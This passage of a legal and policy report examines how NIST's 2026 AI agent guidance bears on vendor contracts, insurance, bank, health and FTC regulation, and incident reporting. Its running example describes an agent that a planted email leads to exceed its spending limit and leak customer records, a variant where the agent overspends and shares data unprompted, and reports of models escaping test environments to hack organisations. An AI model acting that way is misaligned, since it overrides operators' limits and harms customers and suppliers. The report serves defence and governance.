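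Loring and Lee predicted that defence procurement authorities would adapt NIST's frameworks. Section 1513 supports that prediction, although Congress had passed it two months before they wrote. A company can search its solicitations and contracts for NIST document numbers to check whether its government customers already ask for the frameworks.

### Supplier terms for agents

Private companies can write similar duties into their contracts without any federal programme. Loring and Lee recommend that contracts with agent vendors cover liability for unauthorised actions, access to logs, the speed of revocation and the customer's right to audit. They also suggest asking whether an agent can increase its own permissions. Many older software contracts don't address these points because ordinary software didn't place orders on its own.

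The parties first need to define an unauthorised action. In the distributor example, the agent placed the $48,000 order through a valid account, so the vendor could argue that the order was technically authorised. The distributor would point to the $5,000 limit in the prompt. A better contract would name the place where the customer records its limits and define any action that exceeds one of them as unauthorised. The vendor will probably insist on a settings page with limits its software can enforce, and the distributor should agree, because that would also make the limits more effective.

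The contract can then divide the losses. Suppose the distributor spends $10,000 to cancel the order and compensate the supplier, and $90,000 to investigate the leak and notify the 10,000 customers. It pays the vendor $20,000 a year. These invented figures leave out any lawsuit by the customers:

| Term in the vendor's contract | Distributor pays | Vendor pays |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is responsible for everything the agent does | $100,000 | $0 |
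| The vendor pays for unauthorised actions, up to one year's fees | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Each company pays for failures of the controls assigned to it: spending limits to the vendor, database access to the distributor | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| The vendor pays for unauthorised actions, up to $250,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

The leak cost far more than the order, so the third term leaves the distributor with 90% of the loss even though it seems the fairest. A purchasing manager who worries mainly about overspending could easily negotiate the wrong protection. The last term looks generous if the customers don't sue. If they sued and won another $1 million from the distributor, the total loss would be $1.1 million, and the vendor would pay only $250,000 of it.

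A vendor could reasonably resist the last term. It can't see every permission a customer grants, and a single $250,000 claim would far exceed the revenue from a $20,000 subscription. Its contract with the AI laboratory behind the model may also cap the laboratory's liability at a small amount, so the vendor would bear the difference. A higher price or a duty on the customer to use specified settings could make the risk acceptable.

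These terms don't affect the supplier's and customers' claims against the distributor. The distributor recovers from the vendor afterwards, if the vendor has the money.

**Log access.** The distributor needs the doctored email, the instructions the model received and each action it requested. If the vendor deletes these after 30 days and a customer sues six months later, the distributor may be unable to explain what happened. The contract should say which records the vendor keeps, how long it keeps them and how soon it must hand them over. It should also require the vendor to stop routine deletion once the distributor reports an incident. The defence clause's 90-day preservation rule is a useful starting point, but a private lawsuit can easily begin later.

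**Speed of revocation.** Suppose the agent sends the customer records in batches of 500, one every six minutes from 9:00. The manager sees an alert and calls the vendor at 9:10. If the vendor must cut off access within 15 minutes, the agent sends at most five batches, or 2,500 records. If the vendor has until the end of the next business day, the agent can finish sending all 10,000 before 11:00. The best arrangement lets the distributor cut off access itself, with the vendor's promise as a backup. The promise should also cover access tokens the agent already holds.

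**Audit rights.** A right to audit is most useful before anything goes wrong. The distributor could test whether a planted email can make the agent exceed its limit, or ask for an independent assessor's report if the vendor doesn't want every customer testing its systems. The distributor must then act on the results. As MORSECORP's experience with its consultant's score suggests, a report that a company ignores can later prove that it knew about the problem.

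A customer further down the chain may ask the distributor for the same promises. If the distributor's vendor has ten days to supply logs, the distributor shouldn't promise to give them to the hospital within 24 hours. The defence clause avoids much of this mismatch by requiring contractors to pass on the same wording, and a private company can do the same with its most important terms.

### Promises of "NIST compliance"

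NIST had no finished set of AI agent standards in early December 2026. If a distributor's sales staff described a product as "compliant with NIST's AI agent standards", a customer could argue that the phrase meant the October practices, the November draft or something else, and the distributor would have to defend a promise whose content the two sides had never agreed on.

A promise to follow a draft is risky even if the contract names the draft. After comments close on 18 December, NIST may remove a recommendation or change it so that a system built to the draft no longer meets the final version. The distributor might then need two sets of controls, one for a customer whose contract uses the draft and another for a customer that wants the final version.

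A promise to follow NIST guidance "as amended" has the opposite problem, because NIST could increase the distributor's duties without either party's agreement. The Defense Department had far more staff to manage such changes than a distributor does, yet it still chose to specify a fixed version.

A safer promise names the control, the document, the version and the system. For example, the distributor could promise to apply AC-6 and AU-10 from Revision 5 of SP 800-53 to its purchasing agent by 1 March 2027, and to discuss any later revision within 90 days of publication. It could also copy the defence clause's allowance for equally effective alternatives. This wording would be less impressive as marketing, but the distributor could prove that it had kept the promise.

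### Insurance exclusions

The distributor's insurance may not cover the losses that its contracts leave it with. Trout and colleagues explain in their report on insuring agents that most insurance covering agents today is "silent", meaning that it comes from older policies that neither expressly include nor exclude AI. This may help a policyholder, because an insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies. But it also means that insurers didn't price the risk, and they have begun to add exclusions.

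The wording of AI exclusions varies widely. Verisk, whose ISO forms many American insurers use, prepared optional generative AI exclusions from January 2026 for general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries, property damage and certain other harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, covering claims based on almost any use of AI by anyone, for policies that cover managers' decisions and professional mistakes. Under such wording, a company could lose cover because a contractor used an AI tool without the company's knowledge.

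The distributor might find that several policies each miss part of its loss:

- General liability insurance probably wouldn't pay for either event, even without an AI exclusion, because an unwanted order is not property damage and many policies exclude data leaks.
- Cyber insurance is the likeliest source of payment for the leak. The insurer may still ask whether anyone broke into the system, since the distributor had given its own agent access to the records.
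- Crime insurance may cover an employee whom a swindler tricks into sending money. Here software made the mistake, and the $48,000 order went to a genuine supplier that stole nothing.

The distributor should therefore ask its insurer about this exact sequence of events and get the answer in writing. A general assurance that the policy "covers AI" wouldn't specify which part of the loss the insurer would pay.

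Even insurers that want to cover agents may exclude the cause of the distributor's loss. Trout and colleagues recommend clear AI cover but advise insurers to exclude some risks that could hit many customers at once, such as failures at the companies that supply models. They report that three suppliers account for over 80% of deployments. If thousands of agents followed the same planted instruction because of one weakness in a popular model, an insurer might call this a supplier failure, while the distributor would call it an attack on its own agent. Coverage would then depend on the policy's definitions.

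Insurers can also bring NIST's guidance into contracts through their application forms. An insurer might ask whether every agent has its own credential and whether spending limits are enforced outside the model. A company that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had wrongly said it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The two companies agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. A distributor that says its agent has its own credential, when the agent actually uses the manager's password, also risks losing its cover.

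### AIUC-1 and private certification of agents

Some insurers would prefer an outside assessment to a form the applicant fills in. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) introduced AIUC-1, a private standard for agents that covers subjects such as security, data protection and reliability. Auditors review a company's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. AIUC maps the standard's requirements to NIST's AI RMF, but NIST doesn't issue or supervise AIUC-1 certificates.

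Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should consider such audits when deciding whom to insure, and perhaps cover only companies that meet certain standards. They point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. If insurers adopted this approach widely, a company might need a certificate to buy insurance, and its customers might require the insurance. A private standard could then become hard to avoid even if no regulator adopted it.

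Trout works for AIUC, which benefits if insurers rely on certificates. Many of the report's other contributors work for insurers, universities and AI laboratories, but according to the report, only Trout necessarily endorses every claim in it. Even so, an insurer that pays for accidents has a good reason to want accurate tests, and Underwriters Laboratories shows that this incentive can produce them.

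There is much less evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses. Trout and colleagues say that agents change too quickly for insurers' usual method of predicting future claims from past ones. These rapid changes also make it difficult to use claims data to show that a certificate lowers risk. Trout and colleagues propose performance tests instead, but past results may be a poor guide to an agent whose vendor has since replaced the model.

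A certificate for the vendor's product also doesn't cover how the distributor uses it. The agent might pass every test in the vendor's laboratory and still send out customer records after the distributor connects it to an open mailbox and the full database. Before relying on an AIUC-1 certificate, the distributor should ask for the test report and check which version of the agent was tested, what access it had, and whether the testers planted instructions in its email.

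## What regulators expect in finance, health care and consumer protection

Banks, hospitals and brokerage firms have to satisfy regulators as well as customers and insurers, and much of what regulators want isn't written in any rule. A supervisory expectation is a practice that examiners look for when they judge whether a company is meeting an existing legal duty.

Suppose a national bank uses an agent to pay suppliers' invoices. Federal law requires the bank to operate safely and soundly but doesn't mention agents. An examiner who finds that the agent runs on an employee's login, with no payment limit, can still conclude that the bank is falling short of that standard. The bank can argue that another control works just as well, but it has to persuade the examiner. That argument would fail if a regulation required a separate credential for every agent, and the bank wouldn't need to make it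 if separate credentials were only recommended.

A bank examiner may issue a criticism as a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that management has to address. A bank that doesn't address it risks a formal order. Loring and Lee told companies to assume that the health department, the financial regulators and the Department of Education will adapt NIST's frameworks to their own regimes. So far, most of the evidence that regulators are doing this comes from finance.

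### The Treasury's framework for financial firms

In early 2026 the U.S. Treasury published a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, along with a lexicon of AI terms. According to its *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, the framework adapts NIST's AI RMF to the operations, regulation and consumer-protection duties of financial firms. *AI in the Crosshairs*, an alert from the law firm Taft, reports that more than 100 financial institutions helped develop the framework, with input from NIST and other agencies.

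The Treasury's version of the AI RMF adapts a framework general enough for any industry into much more specific guidance for financial institutions. It has a questionnaire that helps a firm work out how far it has adopted AI, and 230 control objectives sorted by stage of adoption, as Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains. A credit union with one pilot project can therefore start with fewer objectives than a bank that uses AI in most departments.

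The framework is voluntary, and the Treasury's policy staff don't examine banks, but the framework could still influence examinations. The Treasury said the lexicon would support more consistent supervision, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* notes that many of the controls call for evidence "expected to withstand audit and supervisory review". The firm also thinks state regulators look to guidance like this for emerging best practices. A bank that has recorded who owns each AI system will have an easier time with an examiner, but that doesn't mean an examiner would criticise a bank for skipping one of the 230 objectives.

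Loring and Lee can fairly cite this framework as an example of a NIST text adapted for one industry. But the NIST text was three years old and not about agents, and both versions are voluntary.

### Model-risk guidance and its exclusion of agents

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on how to test and monitor those models. Many banks treated the guidance as nearly mandatory.

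On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the new guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

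The exclusion can mean that the guidance covers only part of a process. For example, a lending agent might collect an applicant's documents, send the figures to an ordinary credit-scoring model and then write to the applicant. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent, though the bank's duties under lending and consumer law cover both. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agents themselves.

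In April, the banking regulators said they would soon ask the public about banks' use of AI, including agents. NIST had already asked similar questions in January.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

Banking regulators started asking about AI without waiting for guidance. They had begun doing so in routine examinations by June, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) described further efforts to contain AI risks, citing six people familiar with the matter.

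On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, announced in the bulletin OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The OCC (2026) suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow, with less weight given to the system's technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

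According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent is and isn't meant to do before deploying it, along with who may start it, what data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The framework treats the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of the "attack surface", the places where an attacker could get in.

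It also distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches and can step in. The bank with the invoice agent might require approval for any payment over $10,000 and let an employee monitor the smaller ones. The employee needs a practical way to stop the agent before the money leaves, because an alert afterward is of little use.

Much of this resembles what NIST's staff recommend. A bank that gave its agent a separate credential, narrow permissions and a named owner would have good answers to several of the OCC's questions. Banks and their examiners have dealt with access controls and payment approvals for decades, so the OCC may not have taken its ideas from NIST.

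Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC says the framework creates no expectations for banks and that banks need not use it to assess themselves. But if examiners have a list of subjects to consider, a sensible bank will prepare for them. The disclaimer does limit examiners, who can't criticise a bank merely for departing from the framework and must connect the problem to safe and sound operation or to a specific law.

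That connection may also be harder to make now. On 27 August the OCC (2026) announced a final rule, issued jointly with the FDIC, on unsafe practices and matters requiring attention. The rule directs examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. An examiner would therefore have much firmer grounds for objecting to an agent that can send $5 million abroad without approval, which is a financial risk, than to an incomplete list of agents, which looks like a documentation problem.

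The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap limits on bank examiners, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A group of attorneys general wants Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had left agents out of their guidance for most of the year (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). A small state-chartered bank could therefore get more detailed questions about its agent than a national bank.

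### FINRA on supervising agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Unlike NIST, it can fine those firms. It covered AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, two months before NIST launched the initiative.

FINRA added no rule for agents. The *GenAI* section of its report explains that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. The most important is Rule 3110, which requires a firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, disclose sensitive data, or take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct how they reached a result. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents'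 access to systems, track their decisions and restrict their behaviour, and where to include human review.

These are points firms "may wish to consider", so they aren't requirements. But a firm that ignored all four and then lost a client's money would struggle to show that its supervisory system was reasonably designed.

Good access controls don't by themselves make a brokerage firm compliant. Suppose a broker's AI agent has its own credential and may move up to $200,000 a day within a client's account. It misreads a note from a retired client and puts $150,000 of the client's savings into a speculative fund. The agent stayed within its limit, and the log correctly records every step, but the firm may still have broken its duty to act in the client's best interest. FINRA would ask why nobody reviewed such a large change in a retired person's investments.

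FINRA may issue more guidance and has asked firms for feedback to inform it. The request appears in its blog post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which discusses agents that can devise trading strategies and execute trades.

### What banks asked NIST to do

The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, jointly answered NIST's January questions. They asked NIST to focus on voluntary, technology-neutral guidance and to bring interested parties together to agree on a concise set of documents, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026).

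Banks have an interest in keeping the guidance voluntary, because they already answer to several regulators and don't want another source of criticism. A concise set of agreed documents would also let a bank that buys agents from ten vendors ask them all the same questions.

In its *Letter to NIST Concerning AI Agents* (2026), the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), which represents smaller banks, recommends treating agents as a higher-risk category of AI because they take actions as well as generate text. It also proposes a "Know Your Agent" approach, modelled on the rules that require banks to check customers' identities. A bank would establish which agent is acting, what it may do and who approved those permissions.

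The OCC's November framework is closer to the large banks' position, since it tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. But it also emphasizes consequences, so many agents would still face stricter controls simply because they can move money.

### Patient data and the minimum necessary

Federal privacy rules under HIPAA require hospitals, insurers and their contractors to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient data they use, disclose or request to the minimum necessary for the purpose. Loring and Lee ask how this requirement can work when an agent decides what information to access.

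The minimum-necessary rule does not apply when a health-care provider requests or receives patient information for treatment, so a hospital can send a patient's full record to a specialist who needs it. The rule still applies to billing and other administrative work.

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay a hospital for a patient's knee operation, and a billing employee asks an agent to prepare an appeal. The agent can search the hospital's medical records, scans, laboratory results and billing files. These four systems hold 1,200 documents about the patient, but the appeal needs only six, including the surgeon's report and notes from earlier physiotherapy.

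The hospital has to decide in advance which kinds of record the appeals job requires. It can let the agent choose documents within those limits, but it can't leave the limits to the agent. If a regulator later investigates, the hospital would want evidence like this:

| What the hospital needs to show | In the agent's permissions | In the logs |
|---|---|---|
| It decided what the job requires | A written role for appeals that lists the permitted kinds of record | The employee who started the task, and its purpose |
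| The agent could reach only those records | Access to one patient, in the permitted categories, until the task ends | Every document the agent opened and every request the systems refused |
| The insurer got no more than it needed | A block on sending a whole record without approval | The six documents sent, the recipient and the time |

Under HIPAA, examining data inside a hospital counts as using it, so the "minimum necessary" rule covers everything an agent opens as well as what it sends. An agent might need only six documents out of 1,200. If it opens 40 to find them, the hospital has a reasonable defence, because a human clerk would also have had to look through some irrelevant ones. If it reads all 1,200, including a psychiatrist's notes, only because the model can process them quickly, that would be much harder to justify. The hospital could reduce the problem by letting the agent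 search titles and dates first and open only the likely matches.

Even a complete log records only what the agent opened, so someone still has to compare that with what the appeal required to decide whether the data was necessary. The log can also create a privacy problem, because the agent's instructions and results will often contain the patient's details. A vendor that stores such logs for the hospital normally needs a HIPAA contract and has to protect them.

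Loring and Lee also ask who documents a disclosure when an agent shares its findings with doctors. HIPAA gives patients a right to a list of certain disclosures, but the list excludes those made for treatment, payment or the hospital's ordinary operations. Neither the specialist's copy nor the insurer's appeal would have to appear on it.

HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to keep activity records, limit access to "persons or software programs" that have been granted it, and assign each user a unique identifier. A hospital whose agent uses a nurse's login therefore already has a compliance problem, regardless of what NIST publishes.

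NIST's guidance is more useful here for explaining how to comply. NIST has long published a voluntary guide to implementing the HIPAA Security Rule, and a similar guide for agents could show hospitals how to limit an access token to one patient and one task. The health department can also rely on NIST's work in its own guidance, as it did in 2009 when it named NIST's encryption publications in its guidance on which stolen data triggers a duty to notify patients. The law also requires the department to consider established security practices when it sets penalties, but that requirement does not change the minimum-necessary rule.

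### The FTC's use of NIST frameworks

Most companies, including the distributor with the purchasing agent, have no examiner. They are more likely to deal with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. It usually investigates after a complaint, a news report or a breach.

A practice is deceptive if a company misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Suppose the distributor's privacy policy says that only employees who need customer records can see them, but its purchasing agent can open all 10,000. That statement was false before the doctored email arrived, so the FTC could object to it even if no records had leaked.

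A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Customers can't inspect an agent's permissions, and the distributor gained almost nothing by leaving the database open. The FTC would have a decent argument that this was unfair, at least if the records exposed individuals or small businesses to fraud. The test resembles negligence law's comparison of costs and risks, but the FTC can bring its case without an injured customer willing to sue.

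The FTC has used NIST's frameworks mainly as a reference. In a 2016 post, FTC staff rejected the idea of "complying" with the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) but regarded it as consistent with the agency's approach to reasonable security. They also matched past FTC cases to the framework's functions, such as protecting data and detecting intrusions. A company that has followed the CSF can use that as evidence of reasonable security, but it is not exempt from FTC enforcement.

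NIST's work matters more when a company advertises its security. In 2016 Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sold software to dentists, agreed to pay $250,000 to settle FTC charges over its claims about encryption. The FTC alleged that the claims were misleading, citing the software's use of a weaker method than the encryption standard NIST recommended.

The same could happen with agents. If a vendor advertises "industry-standard agent security" after NIST finishes its control overlays, the FTC might compare the product with those overlays. Until then, it has a weaker basis for doing so.

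*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) gives the FTC another reason to want precise technical texts. In that case, a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to establish a reasonable security programme, because the order didn't specify what the laboratory had to do. An order requiring the distributor to apply least privilege to every agent with access to customer data would be much easier to enforce. Enforceable orders matter because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order.

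The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses outside banking, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans. They must restrict access to customer information according to need and log what authorised users do. A dealer that gives an AI sales agent access to every loan application should check that it complies with this rule before turning to NIST's standards.

The FTC has taken limited action on agents themselves. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which marketed its conversational software as a replacement for human sales staff. The case concerned promises about earnings and refunds, not an agent that had exceeded its authority. The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over a planted instruction or an unauthorised purchase, or to have relied on NIST's agent publications in any of its cases.

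### Whether regulators will adopt the agent work

No regulator in finance, health care or consumer protection appears to have cited NIST's 2026 agent publications as a basis for its expectations by early December. The Treasury adapted the older AI RMF. FINRA lists NIST among its further resources, but its report came out before the initiative began. The OCC cites a statute and the September executive order for its definitions, and its summary of the examiners' framework doesn't mention NIST. The NSA and CISA co-wrote the October practices on incidents as security agencies, not as supervisors of banks or hospitals. Most examination findings are confidential, so examiners may have used NIST's texts without the public knowing.

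The best evidence for eventual adoption is how the OCC examines cybersecurity. The OCC's *Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program References* shows that the agency organizes and numbers its examination procedures by the CSF's functions and categories. If NIST added material on agents to the CSF, examiners would have an obvious place for it in their procedures.

Even this example supports only a modest version of Loring and Lee's forecast. The OCC updated the programme in September 2026 to keep it aligned with the CSF, but added no procedures and repeated that banks may choose other frameworks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Updates Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program Structure, Keeps Procedures Unchanged* (2026). The update apparently brought in CSF 2.0, which NIST had published 31 months earlier. If the October practices took as long, they would reach examiners in May 2029.

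Others think regulators have most of what they need. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can use existing tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. FINRA and the OCC similarly apply general duties to new technology. A rule about supervision or safe operation won't become obsolete when vendors change their products, but it doesn't specify how an examiner should test whether an attacker can take over a payment agent with a planted email. Regulators could use NIST's catalogue of attacks for such tests without making any of it compulsory.

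Sector rules will probably also differ from NIST's work because they protect different things. NIST's identity project covers which agent is acting and what it may do. The OCC focuses most on the consequences of failure, HIPAA's main test is whether the hospital needed the data, and FINRA focuses on supervision and the client's interests. The knee-surgery agent could have a valid credential and still read more data than it needed, just as the broker's agent made a bad investment while staying within its limits.

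Pillsbury's forecast that NIST's work may influence supervisory expectations fits this record better than Loring and Lee's prediction of regulatory adoption in 2027. Regulators seem more likely to borrow NIST's terms and test methods for examination manuals than to order companies to follow its documents. A bank or hospital can build its agent controls on NIST's material, but it should organise its compliance evidence around the duties its regulator enforces.

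## Agent incidents and duties to report them

After an agent causes harm, a company may have to tell its customers, a regulator or investors within days. NIST's advice on such incidents is voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices on 16 October 2026, after a summer in which several leading AI companies said their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

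Four of the practices cover what a company should do with information after an incident: collect, retain and analyse evidence; coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; and share information publicly.

The three agencies wrote mainly for those who train or test highly capable agents, but NSA (2026) said in a press release four days later that the agencies "strongly encourage all organizations utilizing SI" to adopt the practices. This includes the distributor with the purchasing agent. If its customers sued, their lawyer would probably quote the press release, and the distributor would reply that the practices themselves describe a narrower audience.

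### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

The practices deal with what NIST, NSA and CISA call "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set to define the task or keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore treat an action resulting from a prompt injection as instructed, and don't count it as the primary cause of a control incident.

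Under the federal definition, a cybersecurity incident endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, or violates a law or security policy. The information or system is the target of such an incident, whereas a control incident comes from an AI system. An agent that breaks into another company's server without instructions causes both kinds of incident. But an agent can cause a control incident outside computer security, for example by moving machinery or making a financial transaction without permission.

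The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

NSA's press release defines a control incident more loosely, as an agent taking significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". This definition doesn't mention who instructed the agent. If an attacker tricks an agent into placing an order, the order is outside the user's intent, so it would meet the press release's definition but not the one in the practices. A company that writes "control incident" into a contract should copy the longer definition from the practices, including the footnote on prompt injection.

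### The distributor's incident with and without the email

In the original example, the agent followed instructions in the doctored email to order the stock and send out the customer list. The loss is a cybersecurity incident because an outsider obtained confidential records without permission. It is not primarily a control incident, even though the agent exceeded its $5,000 limit, because the agent took both actions as instructed.

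Now suppose there was no doctored email. The agent works out from old invoices that large orders cost less per carton, and places the $48,000 order to get the discount. It then sends the supplier all 10,000 customer records to help it forecast demand. Nobody told the agent to do either, and it broke an explicit spending limit and an implicit rule against sharing customer data. This is a control incident, even though the distributor lost the same money and records as it did with the doctored email.

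| What happened | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? | Might the distributor have to notify customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email caused the order and the leak | Not primarily | Yes | Yes, if the records were sensitive |
| The agent placed the order unprompted and sent no records | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| The agent sent the records to the supplier unprompted | Yes | Probably | Yes, depending on the records and the state |
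| The payment system blocked an unprompted order | Probably a near-miss | Doubtful | No |

An attacker and an agent can also each be responsible for part of a single event. For example, the attacker might use the email to request only names and addresses, and the agent might add bank details without being instructed to.

The distributor can't classify the event without evidence. If someone deletes the doctored email, the logs may make it look as if the agent decided by itself to buy $48,000 of stock. The distributor might then spend weeks asking its vendor about a fault in the model while the attacker sends the same email to other companies. That is another reason to keep the email as well as the log. In November, NIST listed evidence collection among its subjects for future work, along with an update to SP 800-61, its general guide to cybersecurity incident response.

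### Binding duties to report

The cause of an incident matters much less under the laws that require companies to report. They depend mainly on what harm occurred and what kind of company suffered or caused it:

| Source of the duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| State breach-notification law, with California as the example | Someone acquires certain unencrypted personal data without authorisation | 30 calendar days after discovery; if more than 500 residents are affected, 15 more days after notifying them to send a sample notice to the attorney general | The affected residents and, in larger breaches, the attorney general |
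| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule of 2023 for public companies | The company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor | Four business days after that decision | Investors, through a public filing with the SEC |
| Federal banking regulators' rule of 2021 | A bank determines that a computer-security incident has seriously disrupted its business, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after that determination | The bank's main federal regulator |
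| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | A developer of the largest models discovers a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority in the 24-hour case |
| The October practices | A control incident | No binding deadline | Affected parties, the government and the public |

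Every state has a breach-notification law. Some states set a deadline in days, while others require notice without unreasonable delay. The laws usually cover a person's name combined with sensitive information, such as a Social Security number. Exposing a list of business addresses and past orders wouldn't normally trigger them.

In the original example, the distributor would probably have to notify customers if the records were sensitive, because a stranger acquired their data, even though the distributor's own agent sent it. In the version without the email, the recipient is a genuine supplier that may delete the file the same day. Many states excuse a company from giving notice if it investigates and reasonably concludes that harm is unlikely. California has no such general exception, so the distributor might have to notify its Californian customers but not those in a neighbouring state.

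The SEC's rule could also apply when no attacker is involved. It covers "unauthorized" events on a company's systems, and the SEC said when it adopted the rule that an accidental exposure of customer data can count. A public company therefore can't ignore a leak just because its own agent caused it without an attacker. The company must also decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material, so it can't postpone the reporting deadline by refusing to decide.

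Suppose the distributor is a public company and discovers the leak on Monday 1 June. It would have until 1 July to notify its Californian customers. If it decides on Wednesday 3 June that the leak is material, it must file with the SEC by Tuesday 9 June, so investors could learn about the leak three weeks before those customers do. A $48,000 order alone would be unlikely to be material to a public company.

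The banking rule has the shortest ordinary deadline but a high reporting threshold. A bank whose agent pays one invoice twice does not have to report it under this rule. If the agent locks a large share of customers out of their accounts for a day and the bank determines at 10 a.m. on Monday that this is a reportable incident, it must tell its regulator by 10 p.m. on Tuesday.

California's frontier AI law doesn't apply to the distributor. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the break-in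 might meet neither description, although it would clearly be a control incident.

Federal guidance could also gain legal effect through the California law. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and developers can then choose to comply by following it. The state doesn't appear to have designated the October practices. If it did, AI laboratories could meet a legal duty by following these practices, which are now voluntary, but ordinary deployers would be unaffected.

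A 2022 federal act will also require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. Poireault (2026), in *US*, reported in late September that the rule was likely to move forward soon but that key details remained uncertain.

### The criticism that victims are exposed

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". He co-founded Mitiga, which sells help with security incidents, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But the practices do give victims very little they could enforce.

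The company that runs an agent has the logs, the instructions and the ability to stop it. A victim may see only strange activity on its own network, without knowing that an agent caused it or who owns the agent. Under the practices, the victim depends on the operator to notice the incident and choose to call, which may not happen in time. PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an attack on its systems this summer and alerted the FBI itself, and that AI agents were only later found to be responsible.

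NIST, NSA and CISA don't appear to have replied to Parnes, whose article came out on 3 December. Under the practices, organisations should coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which partly answers Parnes. A distributor could set up this channel simply by publishing an email address that someone checks every day. Only a legislature or regulator, not NIST, could require an operator to warn a victim by a deadline or hand over its logs.

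Existing laws fill some of this gap. Breach-notification laws help people whose data leaks, and under California's frontier AI law, both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. But if the distributor's agent in the example orders $48,000 of stock by mistake, no notification statute requires the distributor to warn the supplier before the goods ship. The distributor still has a good reason to call, because it may be able to withdraw the order.

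### Why a company may hesitate to report

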